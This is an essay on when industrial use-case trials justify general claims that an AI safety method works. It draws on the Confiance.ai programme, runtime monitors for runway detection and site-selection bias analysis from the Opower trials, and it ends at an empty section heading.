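# When do industrial use cases generalise as evidence that an AI safety method works?

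## What is being claimed when a safety method is "validated on industrial use cases"?

Companies are building machine learning into products whose failure can injure people, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. Their engineers need safety methods, which are techniques for making these systems safer or for finding out how safe they already are. Research groups often try a new method on a handful of applications that companies supply, and recommend it for general use if the trials go well. The French research institute IRT SystemX (2025) used typical wording when it described the result of Confiance.ai, a national programme with nearly 50 partners, as "a proven end-to-end methodology, validated through industrial use cases". The institute wants this methodology to be adopted as widely as possible, in Europe and beyond. Whether the trials support such wide adoption depends on what "validated"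 means.

### Safety methods and use cases

A runtime monitor is a familiar kind of safety method that watches an AI system while it works and flags inputs on which it shouldn't be trusted. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built several for a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. The simplest computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. If any of the four falls outside its usual range in the training images, the monitor rejects the image as unfamiliar.

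Models tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car's designers intended the car to operate. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may never have learned it if it appeared in only a few training images.

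By contrast, a generator of driving test scenarios finds situations in which an automated car fails, and engineers still have to use those findings to make the car safer. Developers test cars in selected situations, many of them simulated, because proving a car safe by driving it around would take an impractical number of miles. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes older generators that derive these situations from expert rules, recorded traffic and accident reports, and newer ones that use generative models, including large language models. The output is a script for a simulator, a set of trajectories or a synthetic camera scene.

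Some safety methods consist mostly of documentation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". AMLAS supplies argument templates that developers fill in with their own requirements, data and test results. The purpose is assurance, which means giving developers, users or regulators justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. The method succeeds if the argument is clear and sound, which is much harder to score than a detection rate.

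A use case is one concrete application on which somebody tries a safety method, including its system, data, operators and surroundings. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool based methods* gives two examples: Renault's automated inspection of welds on vehicle frames, and Thales's detection of objects in aerial images. A use case includes people as well as software. Renault's engineers had established that the system was feasible, but quality managers hesitated to use it at welding stations where an operator already monitored quality, especially for critical welds. The surroundings are also part of the use case. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The models' results depend heavily on whom a hospital admits to intensive care, which varies with demand and capacity, so the same software in two hospitals can be two use cases.

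### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a research group develops a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs and tests it on six use cases that companies volunteered. The monitor detects 90% of unfamiliar inputs on average across the six. The group then proposes it for all visual inspection and driving systems.

"Validated on industrial use cases" could mean that the method worked in these six applications, that it will work in other applications, or that a system which passed its tests with this method is safe. People often confuse these claims, although they need different evidence.

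The group has the data to check whether the monitor worked in the six applications, which is a claim about the past. Saying that it will work elsewhere is a prediction about applications nobody tried. Safety is a further claim, about a whole system. Even if the monitor detected 90% of unfamiliar inputs in every car on the road, a car could still crash because the monitor missed an unfamiliar input or because the car's model made a mistake on an ordinary one.

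The runway study shows that a safety method can be useful in the case studied without being good enough to deploy. Without monitors, the runway detector made an error on about 20% of the test images. Three monitors in a row caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole test set. Dario and colleagues, who developed the method, conclude that monitors of this kind still leave too little availability for deployment in safety-critical systems.

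Promotional writing tends to be less careful. On its web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy calls the process "peer-reviewed and validated", and a few lines later says it provides assurance that a system will perform safely. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) claim less in their journal article on the same process, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They list applications that include a system recommending sepsis treatment, an emergency brake for pedestrians and a wildfire alert. They call these "some evidence of applicability" and say that their own evaluation through case studies is still under way. They also insist that safety claims only make sense relative to a particular system and its role, environment and hazards.

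A general recommendation to use a safety method depends on the prediction that it will work in other applications. Some companies that adopt the method will test it again on their own systems, which limits the harm from loose phrasing. But if they have to repeat the whole evaluation, the six use cases gave them little more than a reason to try the monitor, and companies that skip the evaluation are relying on a prediction that nobody tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) seems right that even a successful randomised trial supports only a claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting. Extending that claim takes further evidence and assumptions.

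### Use cases, systems and test inputs

Anyone who tests a safety method samples at three levels: use cases, one or more systems or models within each use case, and the inputs or scenarios on which to score the method. The inputs chosen within one use case form its test set.

The runway study covered one use case, aircraft landing, and one model, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5. The test set held 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The researchers created another 33,180 images by corrupting each original in 15 ways, using five kinds of disturbance, such as fog and blur, at three strengths each. The extra images give information about how the monitors behave in conditions such as fog, but they don't add another use case or model.

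The number of models tested matters because some monitors depend on the model they supervise. One of the monitors in the runway study reads values from inside the detector, just before its output, so its results could change with a different detector, even on the same runways. Testing it with five detectors would show whether they do, but not whether the monitor works for weld inspection.

Suppose one of the six companies in the invented example supplies a million photographs of welds from one factory, all taken with the same cameras, under the same lamps, with the same steel and the same few operators. The images give a very precise estimate of the monitor's detection rate in that factory. But if the lamps there are unusually steady, the images don't show how well the monitor works under flickering lamps. The million images still come from one use case, and a thousand images from a second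 factory would be better evidence for the general claim than another million from the first.

Holding back part of the data for testing does not help either. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both parts, so a model scores well without the competence people attribute to it. They cite a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit hospital-specific clues.

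Researchers already deal with a smaller version of this problem within test sets. Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together when splitting their data into training and validation sets, because images of the same runway are too similar. In tests of language models, prompts typically come from a modest number of templates, so the raw number of prompts overstates the information in them, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the number of groups of related questions alongside the number of questions. Studies of safety methods would likewise benefit from reporting separate counts of use cases, systems and inputs.

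### Validity inside and outside the study

Researchers in medicine and social policy have terms for these problems. Internal validity is how well a study shows that the method caused the result in the cases studied. Dario and colleagues score the same images with and without monitors, which makes it fairly clear that the monitors caused the difference. In the invented example, internal validity would be weaker if engineers had adjusted the monitor's alarm threshold on the same inputs they later used to score it, because part of the 90% would then come from the adjustment.

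External validity is how well a result holds for cases that nobody studied. For a safety method, the method's own performance has to hold in those cases. AI researchers' usage can mislead here, because they say that a model generalises when it works on new data. In line with this usage, *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) treats external validity as a property of a model's performance outside training and testing. A monitor could be excellent at detecting where one company's model fails to generalise and still perform badly at the next company.

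The target population is the set of cases a result has to carry over to, which here means all the present and future applications that the general claim covers. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) illustrates how it can differ from what a study covers. A doctor wants to know how a cancer treatment works for patients who may come to the clinic, but the trial behind the recommendation may have enrolled no African Americans, who are at increased risk for many cancers. Even if the trial has no internal flaws, its results can mislead the doctor about the clinic's patients.

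A difference between the study and the target matters only when it involves a moderator, which is a feature of a use case that changes how well the method works (medical researchers say "effect modifier"). Sensor type, the error rate of the underlying model and the skill of the operators are plausible moderators. In the runway study, the monitor of image properties caught all of the detector's failures on images with medium defocus blur, but only about a fifth of its failures on images with light frosted blur. The kind of disturbance that is common in an application therefore looks like a moderator for this monitor.

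Degtiar and Rose list four places to look for differences: subjects, setting, treatment and outcomes. For a safety method, the subjects are the systems and their data, the setting is the factory or road, the treatment is the version of the method and the people who install it, and the outcomes are the measures of success. Differences in treatment are easy to overlook. A monitor that its inventors tune for a month is not quite the same method as one that a plant engineer installs in an afternoon.

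Writers use the word "representative" in several ways, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) collected in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Some assert that their sample is representative without giving reasons. Others mean a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Others mean coverage, with at least one member of every relevant group. The choice of meaning affects which use cases a validation should include. If 95% of inspection systems work indoors, a miniature of 20 use cases contains only one outdoor system, and someone concerned about how the method performs in rain would want more outdoor cases.

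The most useful definition is that a set of use cases is representative when it matches a named target population on the moderators that matter, and the people who chose it state where it under-covers that population. A set can therefore be representative only of a particular population, and a larger set is not automatically more representative. This definition is hard to meet because, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown, and no one has a register of all present inspection and driving systems, let alone future ones.

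### Generalising and transporting

Degtiar and Rose call extending a result "generalising" when the population studied is part of the target population, and "transporting" when the population studied is at least partly outside it. Applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, for example, is transporting.

Suppose all six volunteered use cases were factory inspection. A claim about factory inspection as a whole would be a generalisation, and a claim about cars would be a transport. Testing in more factories of different kinds would strengthen the generalisation, but would provide very little evidence about cars, where the camera moves, the weather changes and a false alarm at speed may itself be dangerous. To transport the result to cars, the group would need to know which moderators differ and how the monitor responds to each, a requirement formalised in the statistical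 literature. The proposal to use the monitor for "all visual inspection and driving systems" involves both a generalisation and a transport.

### What the 90% leaves out

Someone deciding whether to adopt the invented monitor would still lack most of the facts that matter. They wouldn't know the mix of the six use cases, including whether any involved driving, or how much the detection rate varied between them. A 90% average could mean that the monitor detected 90% in every use case, or 99% in five and 45% in the sixth. In the second situation, a moderator probably affects the detection rate, and the sixth use case could be the one that most resembles the adopter's own.

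The group has also not reported a false alarm rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether a monitor with a high detection rate is separating the detector's errors from its correct results or just rejecting everything. At medium defocus blur, the runway monitor achieved its perfect detection rate by rejecting every image, including the 58% that the detector had handled correctly.

The result also depends on which inputs counted as unfamiliar. They may have come from real operation, or engineers may have made them by adding noise to ordinary pictures. It matters, too, whether these inputs caused errors. Dario and colleagues stress that models sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. A monitor could therefore flag 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and still miss many of the model's mistakes. The adopter would also want to know how many models and test inputs each use case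 included, who tuned the monitor, and what the operators did when it raised an alarm.

Finally, nobody has said which companies the group asked to take part, which of them declined, or whether the group started any trials beyond the six it reported.

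## How are use cases chosen today, and how good is the evidence they give?

Companies in a research programme usually supply its use cases, picking them from applications they are already developing. The value of the evidence depends on how the companies pick, what the researchers measure and whether the researchers compare the new method with anything else. IRT SystemX wants companies across Europe to adopt the "proven" methodology from Confiance.ai. This programme is a good first example because its members published their rule for choosing use cases.

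### How Confiance.ai chose its use cases

The French government and a group of large companies funded Confiance.ai with €45 million over four years. It started in January 2021 with 13 founding members, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. Mattioli and Gelin (2021), from Thales and Renault, presented the plan that February as a roadmap "validated by various use-cases", so the programme had chosen to validate its work with use cases before it had any results.

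By October the partners had six use cases, listed in the press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021): scene understanding from a camera, weld inspection, demand prediction for liquid air, aerial photograph interpretation, visual inspection in industry, and collision avoidance for drones. The partners had already used them to assess the programme's first 20 methods and tools, which included ways to measure a neural network's robustness and to build datasets.

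According to *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022), a use case needed a feature built with AI, an objection to that feature from some authority, access to the data behind it, and a product owner who would help evaluate the programme's methods. These conditions are sensible for a project meant to help its members, but they don't produce a representative sample of critical AI systems. They exclude companies that keep their data secret and companies whose engineers have no time to spare.

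Renault's weld inspection met all four. The objecting authority was the factory's quality managers, who were hesitant to accept the neural network. It already classified photographs of welds very well, so the programme set out to build arguments that would persuade them. Researchers blurred the photographs, changed the brightness and added dead pixels, then recorded how the error grew. They also ran existing explanation methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's output, and found that a particular part of the weld had the most influence.

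Quality managers' acceptance of a network is a doubtful measure of whether a safety method works, because a highlighted picture might reassure them just as well when the network is bad. A more convincing trial would also show managers the same kind of evidence for a network with known faults, to see whether they reject that network. When IRT SystemX announced results in March 2024, it called the methods "perfectly applicable" to the weld case but didn't report whether the managers had accepted the network.

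### What the partners measured

CEA-List, a French research institute in the programme, tried its testing tool AIMOS on Renault's welds and on an Airbus use case involving neural networks for collision avoidance. AIMOS changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, so engineers don't need to know the right answer in advance. A slightly blurred image of a weld should get the same verdict as a sharp one, and a drone approaching from the mirror-image angle should trigger the mirror-image manoeuvre. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, 42 of the 45 Airbus networks were more than 95% stable and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

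The institute concluded that AIMOS is easy to use, gives reproducible results and applies to very different use cases. Two use cases can support the last claim, since photographs of welds and positions of drones are very different inputs. But the figures describe the networks and give little evidence of how much AIMOS adds. CEA-List didn't report whether the three unstable networks made more dangerous errors than the others, or whether Airbus's existing tests would have caught them. Stability is also an incomplete measure of safety, because an inspection system that passed every weld, good or bad, would be perfectly stable under blur.

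The clearest improvement was at Air Liquide, an industrial gas company that uses cameras to count bottles stored outdoors. The company had trained its counting model mainly on sunny daytime pictures, and the model did noticeably worse at night and in bad weather. IRT SystemX wrote a library, NeuralDE, that removes raindrops and snowflakes from the pictures and makes night scenes look like day before they reach the model. According to IRT SystemX, the library halved the counting error at night, and Air Liquide put it into production.

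This result includes a comparison on a task the company performs. However, a miscount of bottles is unlikely to injure anyone, and the partners meant their methodology for critical systems. Braunschweig and colleagues had warned that the features offered as use cases were often prototypes or still under development, and that they didn't expect companies to build these features into critical systems soon. Some of the programme's evidence therefore has to be extrapolated to the critical systems its general claim is about.

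The general claim also concerns the whole methodology, while the partners mostly tested its parts. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024), a conference paper from inside the programme, reports that researchers had evaluated each method separately against a use case. They had not yet tried several methods in succession on the same use case, and the methodology didn't yet cover every engineering step. In its March 2024 announcement, IRT SystemX described the weld case as the first end-to-end evaluation and said companies could apply the methodology "to any business". More such evaluations may have followed before the programme ended late that year, but the results in the institute's 2025 brochure concern individual tools. One of these, a toolbox for finding anomalies in time series, had reached only level 3 of 9 on the usual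 technology readiness scale.

The European Trustworthy AI Association, the programme's successor organisation, now looks after more than 130 of its guidelines and 50 of its tools. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) describes them as "applied and validated over a dozen industrial use cases", including autonomous landing and the analysis of sentiment on social media. With so many guidelines and tools, the number of use cases each one went through matters more than the total, which would be respectable for a single method. CEA-List reported two use cases for AIMOS.

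It is also easy to count the same use case several times. Four exercises used Renault's welds, so together they provide evidence from only one use case. The welds provided the programme's first published results, half of the AIMOS trial and the first end-to-end evaluation. Renault then supplied them for an open competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, whose entrants raised an overall trust score from 30 to 85 with more than a thousand submissions. The competition compared many solutions on the same task, although the industrial sponsor chose what counted towards the score.

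### Singapore's pilot and two smaller trials

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together 17 organisations that deploy generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. The applications in the AI Verify Foundation's *Technical testing of GenAI applications across industries* include an airport assistant, a tool that summarises medical reports and another that screens job applicants. The pilot tested whole applications because most AI safety work had concentrated on the underlying models. Testers looked most often at accuracy, harmful content and unfair bias. Some attacked the applications, some simulated ordinary users, and some had a second language model judge the answers.

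The foundation's summary doesn't explain how the foundation chose the 17 applications, but it describes them, which helps outsiders judge how similar their own case is. Fifteen summarised text. Ten served specialists inside the organisation, two served all staff, and five served customers or the public. In 12, a human reviewed or shared the work. For a company that runs a public chatbot without human review, the most relevant evidence therefore comes from the few applications that resemble its own.

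The foundation drew modest conclusions. It advises organisations to work out which risks matter in their own context, and warns that nobody has the right test data ready. It adds that testers may have to inspect an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. These lessons are believable without a control group, since a single organisation with unsuitable test data is enough to show that the problem exists. The foundation also says testers often need language models as judges, because human evaluation alone doesn't scale, but it wants people to check the models' judgements against human ones. To show that such judges work as well as experts, testers would have to compare the two on the same answers in many applications.

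Smaller studies often have only one or two use cases. *POLARIS* (2024), a framework for building trustworthy AI, had its first industrial trial with a small software company whose client was a public body "particularly committed to AI ethics". Such a client probably gives developers time to work through ethical questions, which a client focused on fast delivery might not do.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested their assurance process on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They carried out the assessments themselves and then interviewed six experts. They found the process usable in both organisations, but this doesn't show how well it works when the assessors didn't invent it. They call their findings early evidence and ask for larger and longer studies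 before anyone treats the process as established.

### What reviews of the research found

Many safety methods get less testing than these. Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010), in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, classified two years of papers from the IET System Safety conference, a meeting of a British engineering institution. They found a few observational studies with strong evaluation and many papers offering guidance that nobody had evaluated. Most of these papers didn't contain enough information for others to evaluate the guidance later.

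The evidence for long-established safety standards has a similar problem. After a 2014 workshop, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway concluded in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that there was little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. They argue that careful developers may explain why aviation, an example supporters often cite, has both compliance with a demanding software standard and few accidents. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Similarly, if a trial of an AI safety method recruits only strong engineering teams, it can't easily separate what the method contributed from what the teams would have achieved anyway.

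In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reach a similar conclusion about safety cases, the structured arguments that AMLAS helps developers write. They describe reports of big projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes", which are hard to compare because the systems and reporting styles vary so much. Hawkins is also an author of AMLAS, so this criticism comes from inside the field. They add that poor evidence doesn't mean that safety cases are ineffective, and that any safety activity is hard to evaluate.

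Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, searched for papers that validated a practical AI system. From 142 papers that met their basic criteria, they kept the 90 with the most realistic settings. Even among these, 72% of the studies took place in a setting that was realistic but not real. In another 24%, researchers worked in a real environment with a system that industry wasn't actively using. Only three papers described a system in active industrial use. Of the 90 papers, 76 contained no discussion of the validity of their own results. The search ended in March 2020, so these numbers are dated.

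Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on monitoring deployed AI. Their review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, covers 94 sources, including "grey" literature such as vendors' websites and preprints. It excludes monitoring methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that showed no sign of real deployment. Seventy-eight of the sources presented a method or tool, and the most common form of evidence was a claim without formal evaluation.

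| Evidence offered for the monitoring method or tool | Academic sources | Grey sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only, no formal evaluation | 3 | 42 |
| Test on a public or private dataset | 12 | 10 |
| User study | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 54 |

Sources published in academic venues reported evaluations much more often than sources overall. Of these 24 sources, 21 reported some kind of evaluation, and eight reported one in live production. People working in industry produced 14 of the 24, including five of the eight with a live evaluation. The unevaluated claims came mostly from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One of these companies reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which suggests that customers find it worth having but doesn't show how many failures it catches. The evaluations mostly measured detection and speed,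 and seldom measured whether the people who received the alarms made better decisions.

### What industrial use cases reveal

Laboratory examples would be a poor replacement for industrial ones. In the weld case, the network was already accurate, and the obstacle was that managers wouldn't rely on it. Researchers working with a public collection of weld photographs would have had no managers to convince, and would probably have tried to make the network even more accurate. They would also have had to guess how much blur a factory camera produces. Braunschweig and colleagues stress that only the owner of a use case can say which disturbances are realistic and how a robustness test fits the factory's quality requirements.

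Problems of this sort dominate the literature on deployed monitors. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, the most common difficulty was finding which part of a system had caused a fault, which 31 sources mentioned. Missing skills and unclear responsibilities came next, with 30. Another 15 described trouble with alarm thresholds, which can produce so many alerts that engineers stop paying attention. A researcher who tests a monitor on stored images will encounter none of these problems, however many images they use.

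Researchers can also learn from industrial trials what a method costs and when to use it. Kim and colleagues learned from their two organisations that assessors need flexibility in how they carry out an assurance process, and that its timing in a system's life matters.

A single use case is enough to show that a method is feasible. Before Air Liquide put NeuralDE into production, an engineer could reasonably have doubted that image-cleaning software would be practical in a working inventory system, but that doubt is now hard to maintain. Feasibility is often what a company wants to know first, so a programme that establishes it is useful, even if the result is little evidence of how often the method will succeed elsewhere.

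### Why nobody draws use cases at random

Researchers work with the companies that give them access. They can't draw use cases at random because they have no list of all the relevant applications and no way to make the selected companies take part.

Many companies have good reasons to withhold information. Graydon and Holloway note that a firm may withhold data because competitors could use it to copy the firm's success or because someone could use it to press a legal claim. Some participants in the Singapore pilot are identified only by descriptions such as "European insurer". In Confiance.ai, companies found it hard to share data without giving away intellectual property, and even the design of a network could be a competitive advantage. A company could offer public data or a well-known network instead, but then the researchers rarely learned how engineers had developed and checked the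 original feature. These substitutes were of limited use for testing a tool, and even less for testing a method that covers a whole system.

Funding narrows the choice further. Companies that pay for a programme expect help with their own problems, and the members of Confiance.ai wanted results they could use in their own engineering. Cost also explains why forms of safety assurance are rarely compared on the same system. Habli and colleagues point out that one form is already expensive, so senior managers are unlikely to approve a second just to see which works better.

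Failed trials can go unreported because a company withdraws or researchers quietly drop a tool that doesn't suit the data. Fear of legal claims is probably strongest when a trial has uncovered a serious fault. Confiance.ai's press releases from 2021 and 2024 mention no use case on which a tool failed, but its researchers reported in a scientific paper that none of the dozen or so explanation methods they tested fully solved the problem. Nobody can say how many failures go unreported across the field, because counting them would require a record of trials made before they began.

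Even when everyone acts in good faith, the things that get a use case into a programme, such as an interested manager, well-kept data and engineers with time to help, could also make a safety method work better there than elsewhere. Economists have found the same pattern in trials of public programmes and have measured how large the resulting error can be.

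## How does the choice of cases bias the conclusion?

Case selection bias arises when the chance that researchers study a use case is related to how well the method works on it. Economists call it site selection bias because they usually encounter it in programmes run at many sites, such as schools, job centres or hospitals. If this bias affects the invented monitor's results, the 90% detection rate may be correct for the six volunteered use cases but much too high for companies that didn't volunteer.

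### Two conditions for carrying a result over

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, gives two conditions for generalising a result from studied sites to unstudied ones. External unconfoundedness means that, among sites with the same measured features, the size of the effect doesn't differ systematically between studied sites and the others. External overlap means that every combination of those features in the target population has some chance of appearing in the study. Both conditions assume that the comparison within each studied site is sound.

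Suppose lighting is the only moderator anyone has measured for the monitor. The monitor detects 94% of unfamiliar inputs at the four volunteer factories with steady lamps and 82% at the two with flickering lamps, so the average is 90%. If half of all factories have flickering lamps, the research group can reweight its results and predict 88% for factories in general.

This correction fails if clean lenses help the monitor and the volunteers also clean their cameras more often than other factories with the same lamps. Nobody recorded the cleaning, so nobody can adjust for it, and 88% would still be too high. The correction also fails for cars driving at night if none of the six use cases includes night driving, because the group then has no night-driving result to weight more heavily.

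With one studied site and one target site, external unconfoundedness requires the effect to be the same in both after adjustment for measured features. Allcott thinks this is rarely plausible. With many sites on each side, the effect can vary as long as the differences average out, which they do if researchers pick many sites at random. The usual argument for replication relies on this averaging, which may not happen if the sites select themselves.

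A research group might hope that the features it didn't measure matter less than the ones it did. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) offers a way to think about this. In one example, a Chinese firm tested working from home on employees who volunteered. Their productivity rose a lot, but they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as how well they motivate themselves.

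In their approximation, the total bias is the bias that measured features reveal, divided by the share of the link between participation and effect that those features explain. Reweighting for lighting moved the monitor's result by 2 points. If lighting explains a third of the link, the total bias is about 6 points and the true average is about 84%. Researchers can't estimate that share from the trial, so they have to judge it. A group that reports 88% is also judging that lighting explains the whole link. The approximation works best for small biases, and only when the studied cases belong to the target population, so it could help with factories but not with cars.

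### A formula for the bias

Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart (2013), in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations That Choose Sites Purposively*, express the bias as a product of three factors:

**bias = (correlation between a site's effect and its chance of inclusion) × (standard deviation of effects across sites) × (coefficient of variation of the inclusion chances)**

The standard deviation measures how much the effect varies across the target population. (Only the standard deviation gives a bias in the same units as the effect, although a World Bank blog post about the formula calls this factor the variance.) The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the inclusion chances divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal the chances are.

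The formula follows because a company that is twice as likely to take part counts, in expectation, twice as much in the average. The monitor's expected result is therefore the mean, across companies, of the chance of taking part times the detection rate, divided by the mean chance. Subtracting the unweighted mean detection rate leaves the covariance between chance and detection rate, divided by the mean chance. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which gives the three factors.

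The bias is zero if any factor is zero, which happens if the method works equally well everywhere, if researchers are equally likely to study every case, or if a case's chance of being studied is unrelated to how well the method works there. A programme could recruit only large French companies and still get an unbiased result, provided that size, nationality and anything associated with them make no difference to whether the method works.

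Suppose the monitor's detection rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across all companies in the target population, and a correlation of 0.4 with a company's chance of inclusion. Suppose also that only 4 in 13 companies would ever volunteer, and that the research group is equally likely to pick any of these. The coefficient of variation of the chance of inclusion is then the square root of 9/4, or 1.5, and the bias is 0.4 × 10 × 1.5 = 6 points. A result of 90% among volunteers would correspond to 84% among all companies. Companies that would never volunteer would average about 81%, so the monitor would miss almost twice the share of unfamiliar inputs at these companies as at the volunteers.

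The number of use cases doesn't appear in the formula. If the group recruited 60 companies instead of six from the same willing minority, the result would vary less, but the expected bias would still be 6 points.

Recruitment for real trials is often more selective than 4 in 13. *Using Auxiliary Data to Guide the Recruitment of Sites* (Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi, 2023) gives figures for two American education trials, and Allcott gives them for a job training evaluation. The last column shows the coefficient of variation, assuming that the sites that didn't agree would never take part and that the rest were equally likely to take part.

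| Trial | Sites approached | Sites that agreed or showed interest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic language teaching | 50 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Job training | 200 | 16 | 3.4 |
| Coaching for teachers | 345 | 28 | 3.4 |

With a coefficient of 3.4 and the monitor's standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of only 0.1 would produce a bias of 3.4 points. The coefficient is smaller if refusal is partly random. Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi simulate a milder situation in which half of the schools agree with a probability of 0.5 and the other half with a probability of 0.25. The coefficient is then only 1/3, which would reduce the monitor's bias from 6 points to 1.3. Outright refusal by most of the population is therefore much more worrying than moderate differences in willingness.

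Nobody knows the standard deviation of most AI safety methods' effects across cases, but in other fields it can be large. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) collected results from more than 600 papers on 20 types of development programme, such as cash transfers, and found that the effects of the same type of programme varied a lot between studies. Programmes run by governments also tended to have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. This matters because a government is usually the one that expands a programme after a successful trial.

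### What happened in 111 trials of the same programme

Researchers can measure site selection bias only if they have sound trials of the same treatment at many sites, which is rare. Allcott found such trials at Opower, a company that utilities pay to mail American households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013 Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. The savings ranged from 0.5% of electricity use at one site to 2.6% at another. Differences in the treatment probably explain little of this variation, because the letters were very similar everywhere and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

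Allcott tested how well someone with data from the first ten sites could have predicted the average saving at the other 101. Conditions were good, because the first ten sites were spread across the country and included 508,000 households, and Allcott had details such as income, house size and type of heating. The letters had reduced electricity use by about 1.7% at these sites. Allcott adjusted this figure in two ways for the differences between earlier and later households, and predicted savings of about 1.7% and 1.9% at the later sites.

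The actual average was 1.26%. The predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, about one third and one half of the actual effect. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Adjusting for household features didn't help. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of these homes, so one of the two adjustment methods raised a prediction that was already too high. Predictions for individual sites also didn't correlate with the savings measured there.

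Some of the decline occurred within utilities. They often sent the first letters to heavy users, who have more electricity to save, and later extended the programme to other customers. On average, each new group of customers at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before it.

Utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were also more likely to buy the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Opower's early business came from innovative and non-profit utilities. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until the early trials had succeeded, and then got weaker results. Allcott suggests their customers may pay less attention to information from the utility.

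These mechanisms didn't require anyone to manipulate the evidence. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities, through personal contacts and cold calls, to get the first ten, and had little idea where the letters would work best. Starting with heavy users was deliberate, but it is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. The selection becomes a problem only when somebody uses the early results to predict results elsewhere.

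The academic experiment that preceded Opower fits the same pattern. Researchers hung energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as those at even the first ten Opower sites. Hand delivery may explain part of the difference. Still, a new safety method often follows a similar path, from a demonstration by its inventors to keen early adopters and then to everyone else.

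### Why more trials did not cure the bias

Each of the first 11 Opower sites had a larger effect than the average over all 111, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 had an average effect of only 1.05%. Allcott estimated the overall average from the earliest sites, and again from the same number of sites drawn at random. The estimate from the earliest sites had a larger error, and the two errors only became close once all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included.

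Having more sites made it possible to study moderators such as a utility's ownership or the politics of its area. But predictions that used these moderators were unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and even with more sites they did worse than random selection. The utilities' measured features explained just under a third of the decline over time, and Allcott couldn't identify what caused the rest.

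Even the full set of 111 trials may give a biased prediction of national savings. Multiplying their average effect by national spending on electricity gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion. Adjusting for the known features of the remaining utilities lowers this to $1.45 billion, and unknown features could change the estimate again.

The threshold of 25 sites comes from one programme and one choice of variables, so it isn't a rule for AI. But it suggests caution about adjusting the results of the dozen or so use cases that Confiance.ai divided among all its tools. With so few cases, an accident of one factory can easily look like a moderator in a statistical model.

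In Allcott's study of Opower, a careful trial at another site predicted a site's effect better than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself. Allcott doesn't recommend looser studies at a wider choice of sites. Similarly, a weak evaluation of an AI safety method at a typical company isn't obviously better than a strong one at a company that volunteered.

### When the most skilled people take part

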